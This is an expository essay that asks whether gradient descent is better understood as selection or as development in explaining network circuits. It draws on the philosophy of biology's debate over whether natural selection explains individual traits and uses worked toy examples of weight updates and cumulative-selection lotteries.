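# Gradient descent as selection or as development in explaining the mechanisms a network learns

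## Two ways to explain why a network has a mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The function depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. Training changes the weights, nearly always by some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all of them a small step in the direction that most reduces the network's error. Trained networks contain sets of weights and neurons (the network's simple computing elements) that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers call such a set a mechanism, or circuit.

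Biology offers two models for explaining how a network came to have a mechanism. Natural selection favours some variants over others, while development changes one individual step by step. Writers on machine learning borrow from both, sometimes in the same paper. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force acting on random starting weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, classes the study of how circuits form as "developmental interpretability" and then calls that study an evolutionary lens.

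*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), describes small language models trained on Python code. A string in Python must close with the same kind of quote mark, single or double, that opened it. One of the models picks the matching mark with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a single nonzero weight that joins two nodes. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any quote mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head (a component that carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to tell whether it is single or double.

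Gao and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they froze every node outside a circuit at its average value, but performed far worse when they froze only the circuit's few nodes. These tests leave little doubt about what the string-closing circuit does, but they don't explain why the network has it.

The natural reply, "because it closes strings," gives the circuit's use but doesn't explain how being useful could have put the circuit into the network. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that most work on circuits establishes what a finished model computes and seldom asks "why did these computations develop?"

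### What gradient descent does to a weight

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of a learning system. There is an architecture, meaning the layout of the network; a set of data; a task, which a single number called the loss scores (the larger the loss, the worse the network's errors); and a learning rule. The rule needs somewhere to start, so the program draws the first weights at random. The random choice that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data is the seed. In its plainest form the rule is

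w → w − η∇L

Here w is the weights and L is the loss. The gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight alone increased slightly. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number that scales the step, and the minus sign makes the weights move in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, w. Its only training example has input 2 and correct output 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², and w starts at 1. The network outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. A second step takes the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

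Training a large network applies the same arithmetic to millions or billions of weights at once. The weights produce the error jointly, which the toy case doesn't show, so the size and direction of each weight's change depend on the current values of all the others.

Gao and colleagues trained the network containing the string-closing circuit with AdamW, a common refinement of gradient descent that adjusts each weight's step based on its recent gradients. After every step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They tightened this limit as training went on, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. This is why the circuit is so small; in an ordinary network with the same loss, circuits for such tasks were roughly sixteen times larger. Because training both adjusted weights and removed them, the circuit is a less straightforward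 example than it first appears.

Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training, but that a theory is hard to develop because the ingredients interact in complex ways. Biologists arguing over how a trait arose, by contrast, often lack the fossils. Even with the complete log of a training run, two people could still disagree about whether it shows selection or development.

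### Sorting members and changing members

The contrast comes from a 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books, in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin distinguished two ways a collection of things can change over time. In transformational change, the collection changes because each member does. The stars evolve because every star goes through much the same life cycle, and the Harvard class of 1950 gets greyer because its members are going grey. In variational change, the members already differ from one another, and the collection changes because some kinds persist and multiply while others die out. Houseflies became resistant to the insecticide DDT in this way. Some flies already carried mutations that made them less sensitive to it, and they survived and bred while the spray killed the rest, so the population became resistant without any fly having to become tougher during its own life.

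Lewontin added the condition that the differences arise at random, without regard to whether they would be useful. DDT, for example, did not cause the mutations that happened to protect against it. Philosophers call this blind variation. Lewontin also thought that, as far as anyone knew, variational change occurred only in the living world. If training turned out to be variational, it would be an exception.

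Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, recall that "development" originally meant the unrolling of a pattern already laid down, with the outside world doing little more than triggering it. They reject this as an account of how organisms grow, but keep the idea of a historical process in which each state influences the next, so that the same push has different results at different times. In some strains of fruit fly, for example, a heat shock during one critical four-hour period changes the pattern of veins in the wing, but the same shock earlier or later does not. Only this second, looser sense is likely to fit a neural network, because the network's final weights depend heavily on the data. Timing also matters for networks, since Biderman and colleagues note that data used late in training influences a model's behaviour more than data used early.

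In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober used a classroom example to turn Lewontin's contrast into a point about explanation. In his example, every child in a room reads at third-grade level, roughly that of an eight-year-old. One explanation is how each child came to read that well, through lessons, practice and whatever ability the child started with. Together, these individual histories explain the reading level of the whole room. The other explanation is that someone tested children at the door and admitted only those who read at that level.

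Both answers explain why the room holds only third-grade readers. But the test at the door explains only why a particular child, say Sam, is in the room, not why Sam reads at third-grade level. If the examiner had required a higher level, other children would be in the room and Sam would be outside, reading exactly as well as before.

The examiner provides a selectional explanation, which explains a group's make-up by which members were kept and takes each member's traits as given. The lessons provide a developmental explanation, which explains an individual's trait by how that individual changed over time. Sober then argued that natural selection, like the examiner, does not explain why a given individual has a trait rather than lacking it (the Negative View). The philosopher Karen Neander replied that natural selection can help explain this (the Positive View).

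The classroom example applies easily to whole networks. Suppose an engineer trains twenty networks from twenty seeds, finds that three of them close strings properly, and deletes the other seventeen. All the networks left on the disk close strings because the engineer kept only those that do. But to explain why one of the three, say the seventh network trained, closes strings, we have to look at what happened to its weights. It is harder to say whether selection also took place within that network's own training run, keeping some of its early weights or half-formed circuits and eliminating others.

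### Neander's three questions

In papers of 1988 and 1995, Neander argued that "why does it have that trait?" combines several questions, and distinguished three of them. The first is how this individual developed the trait. The second is why the plan for building the trait persisted and spread once it existed in the population. The third is how that plan arose. For an organism, the plan is largely genetic. The answer to the first question comes from embryology, and the answer to the second is often natural selection. Neander and Sober disagree about the third.

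For the string-closing circuit, the developmental question is how a sequence of weight changes gave this network, from this seed, a neuron that detects quote marks. We can investigate this using weights saved at successive points in training. The question of persistence is why, once a rough quote detector existed, later training strengthened it instead of overwriting it. This question can also be asked about a whole set of networks, such as the engineer's three survivors. The question of origin is where the first rough detector came from. Perhaps the seed happened to produce a few starting weights that responded slightly to quote marks, or perhaps it produced none and the gradient assembled the detector.

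The translation from biology fits poorly at one point. A chick inherits genes from its parents and uses them to build its body, so the plan originated separately from the growth of the individual, often millions of years earlier. A network trained from scratch has no obvious counterpart to the genes. The architecture and the training program are candidates, but they are the same for every seed and contain no quote detector. The circuit exists only in the weights, which serve as both plan and body. The first and third questions may therefore have the same answer for a network, and an argument that depends on keeping them apart in biology may not hold for networks.

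A second difference concerns how well a mechanism suits its task. Birch (2012) observes in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* that one could know everything about how a chameleon builds its sticky tongue and still wonder why the tongue is suited to catching insects. A chameleon embryo has no insects to practise on. Gradient descent, however, computes every step from the network's errors on the data, so a full record of how the circuit developed would already include what made it suit its task. A defender of the developmental reading can take this to suggest that development is a sufficient explanation here. A defender of the selectional reading can reply that a process that keeps responding to success and failure is what people have always meant by selection.

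### Four tests

Almost anyone will grant that training is somewhat like both selection and development, so we can't settle the matter by choosing a label. It is more useful to ask four questions about any process that has produced a trait.

*Were variants present together?* Selection needs at least two candidates at the same time. Levins and Lewontin describe it as turning differences that exist side by side into a difference between earlier and later. In the one-weight example, a single weight changes from 1 to 1.8, so the two values never exist side by side.

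*Were the variants kept for their effects?* A variant may last for reasons unrelated to its effects. Lewontin mentions accidents in small populations and genes that spread because they are on the same chromosome as a favoured gene. Blood's redness is a by-product of the molecule that carries oxygen, and Lewontin adds that most biologists do not take seriously the stories some have invented about why redness would be useful. A group of weights might likewise survive training only because there was no pressure to change it.

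*Did the unit itself change?* The unit is whatever we are counting, such as a child, a fly or a weight. To say that a unit changed, we must be able to say that it is still the same unit. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, notes that people ordinarily rely on continuity for this, as when they treat someone as the person who signed a lease six months ago. A network easily meets this standard, because each training step starts from the weights that the last one left. A circuit may not, if different neurons take over its job halfway through training.

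*Did what was kept shape later variation?* Earlier rounds of sorting don't change what later rounds are likely to produce in single-step selection, but they do in cumulative selection. For example, the flies that survive one spraying are the parents of the next generation, so further mutations tend to occur in flies that are already resistant.

The standard examples come out as follows.

| Case | Variants together? | Kept for effects? | Unit changed? | Later variation shaped? |
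|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children admitted by a test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Children taught to read | No rivals needed | No | Yes | Nothing kept or discarded |
| Houseflies under DDT | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The list deliberately omits the requirement that variation be blind. Gradient descent calculates each change from the loss, so usefulness helps determine the change before it happens, whereas for the flies it mattered only afterwards. Anyone who follows Lewontin in making blind variation part of the definition of selection can immediately rule out selection by gradient descent, but this would leave unexamined whether anything inside the network was sorted.

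The answers can also depend on the unit chosen. In *Philosophy of Biology*, Sober (2000) imagines two lizards on a rock, one with gene A and the other with gene B. The first grows fat and the second grows thin. The frequency of A has increased if one counts cells. But biologists usually count lizards, and there is still one of each, so by that count the population has not evolved.

Something similar happens in a network with just two weights. The network multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. The correct output is 1 for both (1, 1) and (1, −1), so only the first input is useful for predicting it. Suppose both weights start at 0.5, the loss is the sum of the squared errors on the two examples, and η is 0.1. The weights are 0.7 and 0.3 after one step of gradient descent, 0.82 and 0.18 after two, and they continue towards 1 and 0. They always sum to 1, like the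 shares of resistant and sensitive flies in a sprayed barn. If we treat the weights as the units, each unit changed under the third test. But if the units are the inputs, neither changed, since both were there from the start and one displaced the other in determining the output.

The largest unit on the scale is a whole network, compared with others that differ only in their seeds. Chance plays a role like the seed's in fruit flies. The left and right sides of a fly share their genes and surroundings but grow different numbers of large hairs, which Levins and Lewontin attribute to chance events among the cells. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who average over many seeds treat whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise, often without saying so. But those peculiarities may be most of the reason a particular network has its circuit. Biderman and colleagues describe the same split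 in data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained again, while others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each example affected that one model. Researchers often treat the two kinds of method as interchangeable, though they answer different questions.

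## Whether natural selection explains one organism's traits

The usual answer to "Why do you have an opposable thumb?" is that, among your distant ancestors, those with a better grip left more offspring, and you inherited the thumb from them. On the Negative View, this history explains why humans have opposable thumbs but not why you have one. On this view, you have one because of the genes you inherited and the way your hand grew before birth.

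The philosopher Robert Cummins made an early case in 1975 that natural selection doesn't explain an individual organism's traits. He argued that an organism's structure follows from its genetic plan, and that selection can remove organisms with poor plans but can't change the plan of any one organism. Fred Dretske made a similar point about a clock collector, whose taste explains which clocks are in the collection but not why any one clock has its particular mechanism. Sober developed the argument in full in 1984, using the classroom of third-grade readers, and defended it against Neander in 1995.

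According to the Negative View, as stated in Witteveen's *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (2019), if natural selection has favoured trait T over trait T′ in a population, this selection cannot explain why any given member has T rather than T′. On this view, only inheritance and development can explain that.

Under the Negative View, selection can still explain much, including how common a trait is. Cheng (2025), in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, notes that Sober even allows selection to explain why an individual survived and how many offspring it had. Defenders of the view also accept that selection helps explain how a type of trait, such as the opposable thumb, arose. Neander took Sober to be denying that selection is creative, but Sober repeated in 2020 that the Negative View does not concern this question.

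McLoone (2022), in *Natural Selection's Explanatory Scope*, lists this dispute among the live debates in the philosophy of biology. It has also spread to ethics, where some philosophers argue that our moral beliefs don't count as knowledge, because natural selection probably shaped them. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments and the explanatory scope of natural selection* (2021), Witteveen discusses the reply that this argument fails from the start, because it rests on a mistaken view of what selection can explain.

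### Existing and having a thumb

Birch gives the reasoning behind the usual answer in three steps. Selection for thumbs helps explain why your ancestors reproduced. Anything that helps explain why they reproduced helps explain why you exist. And anything that helps explain why you exist helps explain why you have a thumb.

But suppose your ancestors also benefited from having an appendix. By the same three steps, the usefulness of the appendix would help explain your thumb, which is absurd. The last step is mistaken, because a cause can explain why you exist without explaining what you are like. In Sober's example, a sweet tooth explains why Sober orders dessert, and so why the waiter brings one, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream.

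Sober therefore asks a contrastive question, meaning one with a "rather than" in it: why does organism O have trait G rather than trait B? In 1998 the philosopher Denis Walsh defended Sober by pointing out that ordinary English blurs two claims, which logical notation keeps apart. Let P be a population and F a trait:

- Selection explains why [there is an x in P that has F].
- There is an x in P such that selection explains why [x has F].

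Walsh accepted the wide-scope claim and rejected the narrow-scope one. The rules of a raffle, for example, explain why somebody wins, but they do not explain why any particular person won. Walsh thought that Neander had mistakenly inferred the narrow claim from the wide one.

### Sober's family tree

Sober's main argument uses a small family tree of organisms that each have a single parent. Organism 2 has trait B and leaves no offspring. Organism 3 has trait G and leaves two, organisms 4 and 5, which inherit G. Selection for G over B explains why organism 3 bred and organism 2 didn't. Sober denies that it explains why organism 4 has G rather than B, on the grounds that organism 4 would have had G even if organism 2 had bred as well.

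Later writers found gaps in this and filled them. With the additions, the argument as Birch reconstructs it runs as follows:

1. Selection for G over B helps explain why organism 4 has G rather than B only if organism 4 would have had B had selection favoured B.
2. Organism 4 could not have had any parent other than organism 3.
3. Had selection favoured B, organism 3 would either have left no offspring or have left offspring with the traits they actually have.
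4. So it is not true that organism 4 would have had B had selection favoured B.
5. So selection for G over B does not help explain why organism 4 has G rather than B.
6. The same reasoning applies to every trait and every system of inheritance.

Few people dispute the argument's assumption that selection affects whether organism 3 breeds but doesn't change the gene it passes on. If selection for B is strong, organism 4 never exists, and if it is weak, organism 4 exists and has G.

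The last premise extends the argument from this toy case to your thumb, which depends on many genes and two parents. Neander argued that traits built by many genes are an exception, and the philosopher Mohan Matthen argued the same of sexual reproduction. Walsh replied to Neander that a change in selection alone would not change an individual's genes, however many genes the trait involves. Neander's case depends on cumulative selection, which needs a fuller treatment than this argument gives it, while Matthen's depends on the premise about parents.

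### Whether you could have had other parents

Sober's 1995 version left that premise out, and in 2001 the philosopher Joel Pust showed that the argument fails without it. If selection had favoured B, organism 2 would have had offspring with B. The argument has to rule out the possibility that one of them would have been organism 4, and it does so by assuming that an organism necessarily comes from the parents it actually had. Pust called this assumption origin essentialism and traced it to the philosopher Saul Kripke. It fits how most people think about themselves. If your mother had never met your father and had raised children with someone else, none of those children would have been you.

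The clock collector example obscures the issue because a clock exists before the collector sees it and stays the same clock if the collector leaves it in the shop. Natural selection, by contrast, also affects which organisms come into existence. Critics of the Negative View hoped to use this difference to argue against it.

Matthen's example makes the question harder because the two possible offspring share a parent. In the example, organism 1 carries two copies of gene b. Selection has removed the organisms with two copies of gene B, so organism 1 mates with another bb organism, and their offspring is bb. If selection had favored B instead, organism 1 would have mated with a BB organism, and the offspring would have been Bb. Matthen asked what justifies Sober's assumption that these are two different offspring, rather than one offspring that might have had different genes. Matthen argued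 that population genetics does not need this assumption, and that it is better to think of an organism as a container that could have held other genes.

Tim Lewens replied that sex makes no difference to the argument and that the idea of a container is too vague to use. Lewens argued that any precise version of the idea either conflicts with Matthen's other commitments or makes the identity of an organism arbitrary. Pust argued that origin essentialism does not have the unacceptable consequences Matthen attributed to it. Cheng adds that population genetics can't settle the matter, because its models describe abstract populations of genes and traits rather than particular organisms.

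Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, argues that the Positive View needs a theory of identity just as much as the Negative View does. For some years, philosophers had treated this need as a weakness of the Negative View alone. To say that selection explains why this organism has G rather than B, one must describe a possible history in which selection worked differently and this same organism has B. A history in which some organism or other has B isn't enough, because Sober never denied that such a history is possible.

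Helgeson illustrates the danger with an example. Suppose a man says he arrived at work at 9:00 rather than 9:30 because he woke up that morning, when he might have died in the night. If we ask how he could have died in the night and still arrived at 9:30, he shows us imaginary security footage of his colleague Charlotte coming through the door at 9:30.

In everyday cases we avoid this mistake by finding the point where the imagined history splits from the real one. A runner who says "I could have finished the race if I had trained harder" is talking about herself, because both histories contain her up to the day she skipped training. With evolution, the histories split at least a generation before the organism exists, so the life of a thumbless alternative to you shares no part with yours, even at conception.

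Origin essentialism doesn't help the Positive View, since it gives only a necessary condition for an organism to be you. The Positive View needs a sufficient condition, and Helgeson finds that nobody has defended one. Witteveen adds that even with such a condition, a critic would have to show that a change in selection could *cause* you to come from different parents. Nobody has shown this either, so the premise about parents looks safe for now, at least for organisms.

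### Birch's moth

Birch grants the premise about parents but objects to the test that opens the argument. The test is whether the organism would have ended up with the other trait if the selection had been reversed and everything else left alone. Birch thinks such a test misses real causes whenever two of them are each enough to prevent the alternative. For example, a traveller on the way to Paris is stuck in London because there are leaves on the line in London and the drivers in Paris are on strike. Either cause alone would have stopped the journey, so neither passes the test, although a proper explanation would mention both.

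Birch then describes a dark moth whose parents carried the gene variant for dark colouring. Selection against pale moths was so strong that pale parents would have died before breeding. If the parents had carried the pale variant, this moth would never have existed, so it would not have been pale. The test therefore implies that the parents' genes are irrelevant to the moth's colour. Birch finds this absurd and concludes that we should give up the test.

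Birch instead adopts a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens. We first describe the most plausible way the alternative could have come about, then look for the events that would have had to be different, which Strevens calls switching events. For example, Rasputin's killers drowned him rather than throwing him into a volcano because there was a river nearby and no volcano.

To apply this to selection, Birch imagines a population of single-parent organisms with two genes, each with two versions. The first organism has versions A and B. Mutants with only one of these, Ab and aB, are less fit and die out, so three generations later every organism is still AB. For one of these later organisms to have ab rather than AB, its ancestors would have needed two mutations. Selection would also have had to be different, because otherwise the mutants with only one change would have died without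 passing it on. Selection is therefore one of the switching events.

Birch expects the same result wherever unfit intermediate forms separate the actual trait from the alternative, as when we ask why a bat has fur rather than feathers. The same goes for why an organism suits its own environment rather than some other, since its own environment selects against mutations that would make the organism less suited to it. Birch thinks we most need selection to explain this second case.

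Witteveen replies that Birch overlooks that anyone who asks why a moth is dark rather than pale assumes that the moth exists. We may therefore consider only possibilities in which it does. In those, a moth with pale parents is pale, so the parents' genes do pass Sober's test. Witteveen gives the same reply to Birch's use of Strevens. Different selection might be needed for the later organism to exist with ab, but given that it exists, its ancestors' mutations alone determine whether it has AB or ab. Cheng agrees with Witteveen and reports that McLoone does too.

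This seems a good answer about the moth. The bat is harder because the two sides could agree on all the biology, including that this bat could have had feathers only if mutation and selection had both been different. They disagree about whether the difference in selection is part of the explanation or only part of the background that lets us ask the question. Sober's wording puts it in the background, since "why does this bat have fur rather than feathers?" takes the bat's existence as given.

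### What each side is explaining

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. Helgeson observes that supporters of the Positive View often drop the "rather than" and ask why you and I have thumbs, or why cats have sharp teeth. That question doesn't require imagining the same individual with a different trait, so selection can be part of the answer without contradicting Sober.

Bence Nanay's 2005 argument mixes up the two questions. Suppose food is scarce and organism O inherited trait A from its mother. She survived to breed only because her brother, who lacked A, died and left her the food. Nanay concluded that the uncle's death helps explain why O has A. Ulrich Stegmann objected that if the mother had died instead, O would not have existed at all, rather than existing with a different trait. Helgeson's *What Selection Can and Cannot Explain* (2013) argues that Nanay talks past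 Sober.

Cheng explains why both sides can seem right. The statement "O has A" depends on O existing and on there being such a trait as A. If we want to explain the whole fact, selection matters, because it helped to bring O into existence. But if we want to explain only why O has A and not another trait, we take O's existence as given. Cheng uses an example from the philosophy of explanation, the question "Why is the American flag still there?" It might mean why that flag and not another country's, or why there and not somewhere else, and the two need different answers. Cheng considers both questions about O legitimate and thinks that which to ask depends on our interests.

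Walsh proposed another reconciliation in *Fit and Diversity* (2003). He argued that selection and development work at different levels, whereas many biologists treat them as rivals and think development matters only where it limits what selection can achieve. Selection describes statistical change in a population, while development describes what causes individual organisms to have the forms they have. Both are needed to explain why a population consists of organisms that suit their surroundings.

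Birch doubts that development can explain as much as Walsh wants it to. Walsh appealed to plasticity, the capacity of a growing organism to adjust to its conditions. Birch replies that a human baby is as plastic as a young chameleon but won't become good at catching flies by growing up in the same tree. This is a fair objection to relying on development alone, but it doesn't affect Walsh's claim that explanations by selection and by development are compatible. That claim matters more for neural networks, where people often assume they must choose between the two.

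### Selection that reaches an organism during its life

But Cheng argues that even on Sober's own question, the Negative View is false as a universal claim, because it has three kinds of exception.

In the case of symbiosis, an animal picks up a microbe during its life. The microbe comes in two strains, one of which gives the animal trait P1 and the other trait P2. The first strain has outcompeted the second, so the animal picks up the first. If selection among the microbes had favored the second strain, the same animal would have had P2.

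Lewens had already noticed a similar possibility in 2001. A trait might develop properly only if enough of an animal's neighbours have it too, and selection might keep the number of such neighbours high. Lewens therefore limited the Negative View to genes, and McLoone proposed a version about gene variants in 2013.

Cheng uses gene transfer to challenge that narrower version. Bacteria can pass genes directly to one another without being parent and offspring. Suppose a bacterium receives a gene from a member of another species, in which selection has made the gene common. If selection had eliminated the gene from the donor species, the same bacterium would have lacked it. McLoone had replied to a similar objection that a bacterium without the gene would have been a different bacterium, and that such cases are exceptional. Cheng answers that one small addition to the genome does not change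 which bacterium it is, and that gene transfer is common among microbes. We don't call a virus the parent of a bacterium just because it has inserted genes into it.

The remaining case is an imaginary male mouse with only daughters. A gene on its X chromosome produces a molecule that stops sperm without that gene from forming. Sperm with a Y chromosome, which would produce sons, lack the gene, so none of them form. Biologists usually regard similar genes in fruit flies as examples of selection among genes. Cheng argues that selection among genes explains a trait of one mouse in this case.

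How strongly these cases count against the Negative View depends on how broadly one states it. In the first two, selection acts on microbes or on another species, and its effects reach an organism during its life. Witteveen's definition covers only selection within the organism's own population, so neither case contradicts it. Witteveen's answer to Lewens's example would also apply to them. On that answer, when selection changes the conditions in which an organism grows, it is part of the background to a developmental explanation of the organism's trait.

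The mouse is different because the sorting happens inside it. Sober has always allowed selection to explain facts about a population, such as which sperm survive. But producing only sperm of the surviving kind is also a trait of the mouse, so selection among parts can explain a trait of the whole.

### The argument applied to a network

None of these philosophers applies the argument to neural networks, so we have to infer what it implies for them. The network with two weights is a convenient first case. Two steps of gradient descent took w₁ and w₂ from 0.5 each to 0.82 and 0.18, so that the network relied mainly on its first input.

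Now keep the starting weights, the learning rate of 0.1 and the correct output of 1 for (1, 1), but make the correct output for (1, −1) equal to −1 instead of 1. Only the second input is now useful for predicting the output, and the loss is

L = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + (w₁ − w₂ + 1)²

The gradient is 4w₁ for the first weight and 4w₂ − 4 for the second. One step takes the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.7, and another to 0.18 and 0.82. If the loss had favoured the second input, this same network would have come to rely on it, which is what Sober's test requires and what organism 4 could not provide.

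The string-closing circuit probably passes as well. Suppose we had trained the same starting weights on the same Python code in the same order, but with a loss that ignored mistakes about closing quote marks. The network would almost certainly have lacked the circuit. (Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and a network might build part of the circuit anyway if knowing that a string is open helped it predict something else.)

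The premise about parents cannot rule out this explanation, because a network's counterpart to parents, whether that is the architecture, the seed or the starting weights, is the same in both histories. The network also exists before the histories diverge, which happens only when the first gradient is computed from a different loss. Helgeson's everyday standard is therefore enough to identify the network, as it is for the runner.

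The two histories can contain the same network even if nearly every weight has a different value by the end of training. A standard that counted them as two different networks would also imply that Sam, without his reading lessons, would have been a different child, and then not even the lessons could explain why Sam can read.

This does not support the Positive View, because Sober never denied that a process which changes an individual can explain that individual's traits. The loss explains the network's circuit as lessons explain Sam's reading, because the same network was there throughout and training changed it. This persistence keeps the premise about parents from blocking the explanation, but it also makes training look developmental in Sober's sense.

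By contrast, if the engineer who keeps three networks out of twenty had kept the failures instead, the seventh network would have closed strings just as well until it was deleted. The table compares these cases with two of the biological ones.

| Individual | Imagined change | Same individual present? | Different trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism 4 | Selection favours B | Only if organism 3 still breeds | No |
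| Bacterium that receives a gene | Selection removes the gene from the donor species | Yes | Yes |
| One of twenty trained networks | The engineer keeps the failures | Until deletion | No |
| One network in training | The loss ignores closing quote marks | Yes | Almost certainly |

The seed is a harder case than the loss. Suppose the seventh network has its circuit only because its seed happened to give it helpful starting weights. Whether this network would have lacked the circuit with another seed depends on what makes it the same network. If the starting weights are to a network what parents are to an organism, another seed would have produced a different network, and the seed explains only which network exists. If we instead identify a network by its architecture and its place in the experiment, the seed can explain why it has the circuit. Researchers who talk of "rerunning the same network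 with a new seed" are using this looser standard, usually without needing to defend it. There may be no fact that settles which standard is right for networks, but we have to use the same one throughout an argument.

This section has so far treated a whole network as the individual, but Cheng's mouse shows how selection might still help explain an individual's traits at a smaller scale. The makeup of a network's collection of circuits is also a trait of the network. If training keeps some early circuits and eliminates others, selection among the circuits could explain that trait, and Sober's argument is no objection to this. As in the examiner example, selection would explain what a collection contains, with the network in place of the room.

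If the individual is a single circuit, the answer depends on when the circuit began. If the seed supplied a rough quote detector, the detector existed before the fork, and the loss can explain why it grew into part of a string-closing circuit rather than fading away. But if the gradient assembled the detector, a different loss would have produced no detector to compare, and the circuit would be in the same position as organism 4. The loss would explain why the circuit exists, but not why that circuit closes strings rather than doing something else.

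## Cumulative selection in a single changing system

Neander agreed with Sober about selection that happens only once. Her case for the Positive View concerns selection that builds on its own earlier results, and in 1995 she illustrated it with a lottery. The winning ticket is a row of seven numbers, each from 1 to 30. In the honest lottery, a player trying to match the row draws seven new balls on every try. In the rigged lottery, any ball that matches the winning number in its position stays, and the player redraws only the others.

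If numbers can repeat, there are 30⁷ = 21,870,000,000 possible rows, and an honest player needs that many tries on average. If the balls come from one drum and stay out until the row is full, no number can repeat, leaving 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25 × 24 = 10,260,432,000 possible rows. The odds printed in Neander's paper do not equal 1 in 30⁷, but her argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. In the rigged lottery with repeats allowed, each unmatched position has a 1 in 30 chance of matching on each try, and the whole row takes about 77 tries on average. At one try a second, the honest player would wait nearly 700 years and the rigged player a little over a minute.

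The rigged lottery is an example of cumulative selection because the matches already in place change which rows can come up next. A player with six matches needs only one more to win, whereas in an honest lottery the next draw starts from nothing even if the player has just matched six. Keeping only complete rows from honest draws is single-step selection.

Repeating a sort doesn't make it cumulative. Sober described a toy in which beads of different sizes fall through a stack of sieves, each with finer holes than the one above. The average size of the remaining beads falls at each level, but the bottom sieve alone would have let through exactly the same beads.

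Natural selection can make a new combination of genes more likely to arise, as Neander's example with two genes shows. Selection for a useful variant of one gene, A, cannot make a useful variant of another gene, B, arise more often, but it can change which organisms B arises in. If only one of 10,000 organisms that reproduce without sex has A, a new B mutation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in that organism. Once selection has spread A to 9,000 of them, the chance that a B mutation occurs in an organism with A is 9 in 10, so each B mutation is 9,000 times as likely to produce the combination AB. The early geneticist Hugo de Vries, quoted in the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, left out this effect when he described natural selection as "only a sieve" that acts after a new variant has appeared.

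Godfrey-Smith, adapting Neander's terms, distinguishes distribution explanations, which account for why some existing variants are common and others rare, from origin explanations, which account for how the variants came to exist at all. The two-gene example suggests that selection, as well as mutation, helps explain origins, and Birch notes that even the Negative View allows this for types of trait.

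Philosophers define "cumulative" differently, however. Nanay (2005), in *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?*, tests for it by asking whether changes in the things that get copied pass to the next generation. Clay crystals growing in a pool fail this test, because the fastest-growing crystal can displace all the others without its own structure changing. Nanay also remarks that what Sober called cumulative selection would not count as cumulative by Neander's definition. Nanay's argument for the Positive View depends on food being scarce, but nothing is scarce in the rigged lottery, where a matched ball takes nothing from the other positions and the row still fills up quickly.

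The lottery is a better model of a lineage than of an organism, since no organism has its genes repeatedly redrawn during its life. Sober can therefore accept the whole example and still deny that selection explains why an individual organism has its traits. A network in training is more like the row of balls, because it persists as a single thing while its parts change.

### Arthur's three conditions

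Rudy Arthur, a computer scientist at the University of Exeter, argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) that cumulative selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. He wants to explain how some systems become well suited to their surroundings even though only one of each exists. An example is Pando, an aspen grove of about 40 hectares whose trunks all grow from one root system.

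Arthur generalises Neander's lottery to a row of L characters from an alphabet of b. At each try, every wrong character changes with probability μ, and the new character is correct with probability 1/b, so each wrong position becomes correct with probability p = μ/b. Correct characters don't change. In an unordered search the positions can become correct in any order, while in an ordered search they must do so from left to right. Arthur illustrates the difference by changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. Four changes are enough if the intermediate strings can be any letters. If each one has to be a real word, the route is longer, and for some pairs of words there may be none. Requiring real words resembles evolution more closely, because each intermediate organism has to be able to live.

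One of Arthur's examples is a combination lock whose 23 lettered wheels must spell METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, a phrase the biologist Richard Dawkins used for the same purpose. The table gives the average number of tries for Neander's lottery and for this lock when every wrong character changes at each try (μ = 1). The constant γ is about 0.577.

| Search | Formula | Seven numbers (b = 30) | 23 letters (b = 26) |
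|---|---|---|---|
| Random | b^L | 21,870,000,000 | About 3.5 × 10³² |
| Ordered | L/p − (L − 1) | 204 | 576 |
| Unordered | About (ln L + γ)/p | About 76 | About 97 |

The last formula is an approximation, so it gives 76 for the lottery rather than 77. Arthur estimates that, at one guess a second, the random search for the phrase would take 10²⁵ years and the cumulative search about ten minutes. Ten minutes is right for the ordered search, but for a lock whose wheels can be set correctly in any order, the same formulas give about a minute and a half.

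A larger population hardly helps the random search. A billion players making a billion random guesses each could expect to match only about 12 letters, because the length they can match grows with the logarithm of the number of guesses. Arthur concludes that luck on a large scale is a poor explanation of anything complex, and that a single lock that keeps its successes does far better than a billion locks that do not.

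The successes must also last, because if correct letters sometimes change back, the search can lose matches as fast as it finds them. Arthur derives an error threshold, the rate of such changes at which the search begins to fail, of μ/((b − 1)(L − 1)) for the unordered case. For the 23-letter lock the threshold is 1 in 550, so even a small chance of disturbing each correct letter is enough to make the search fail.

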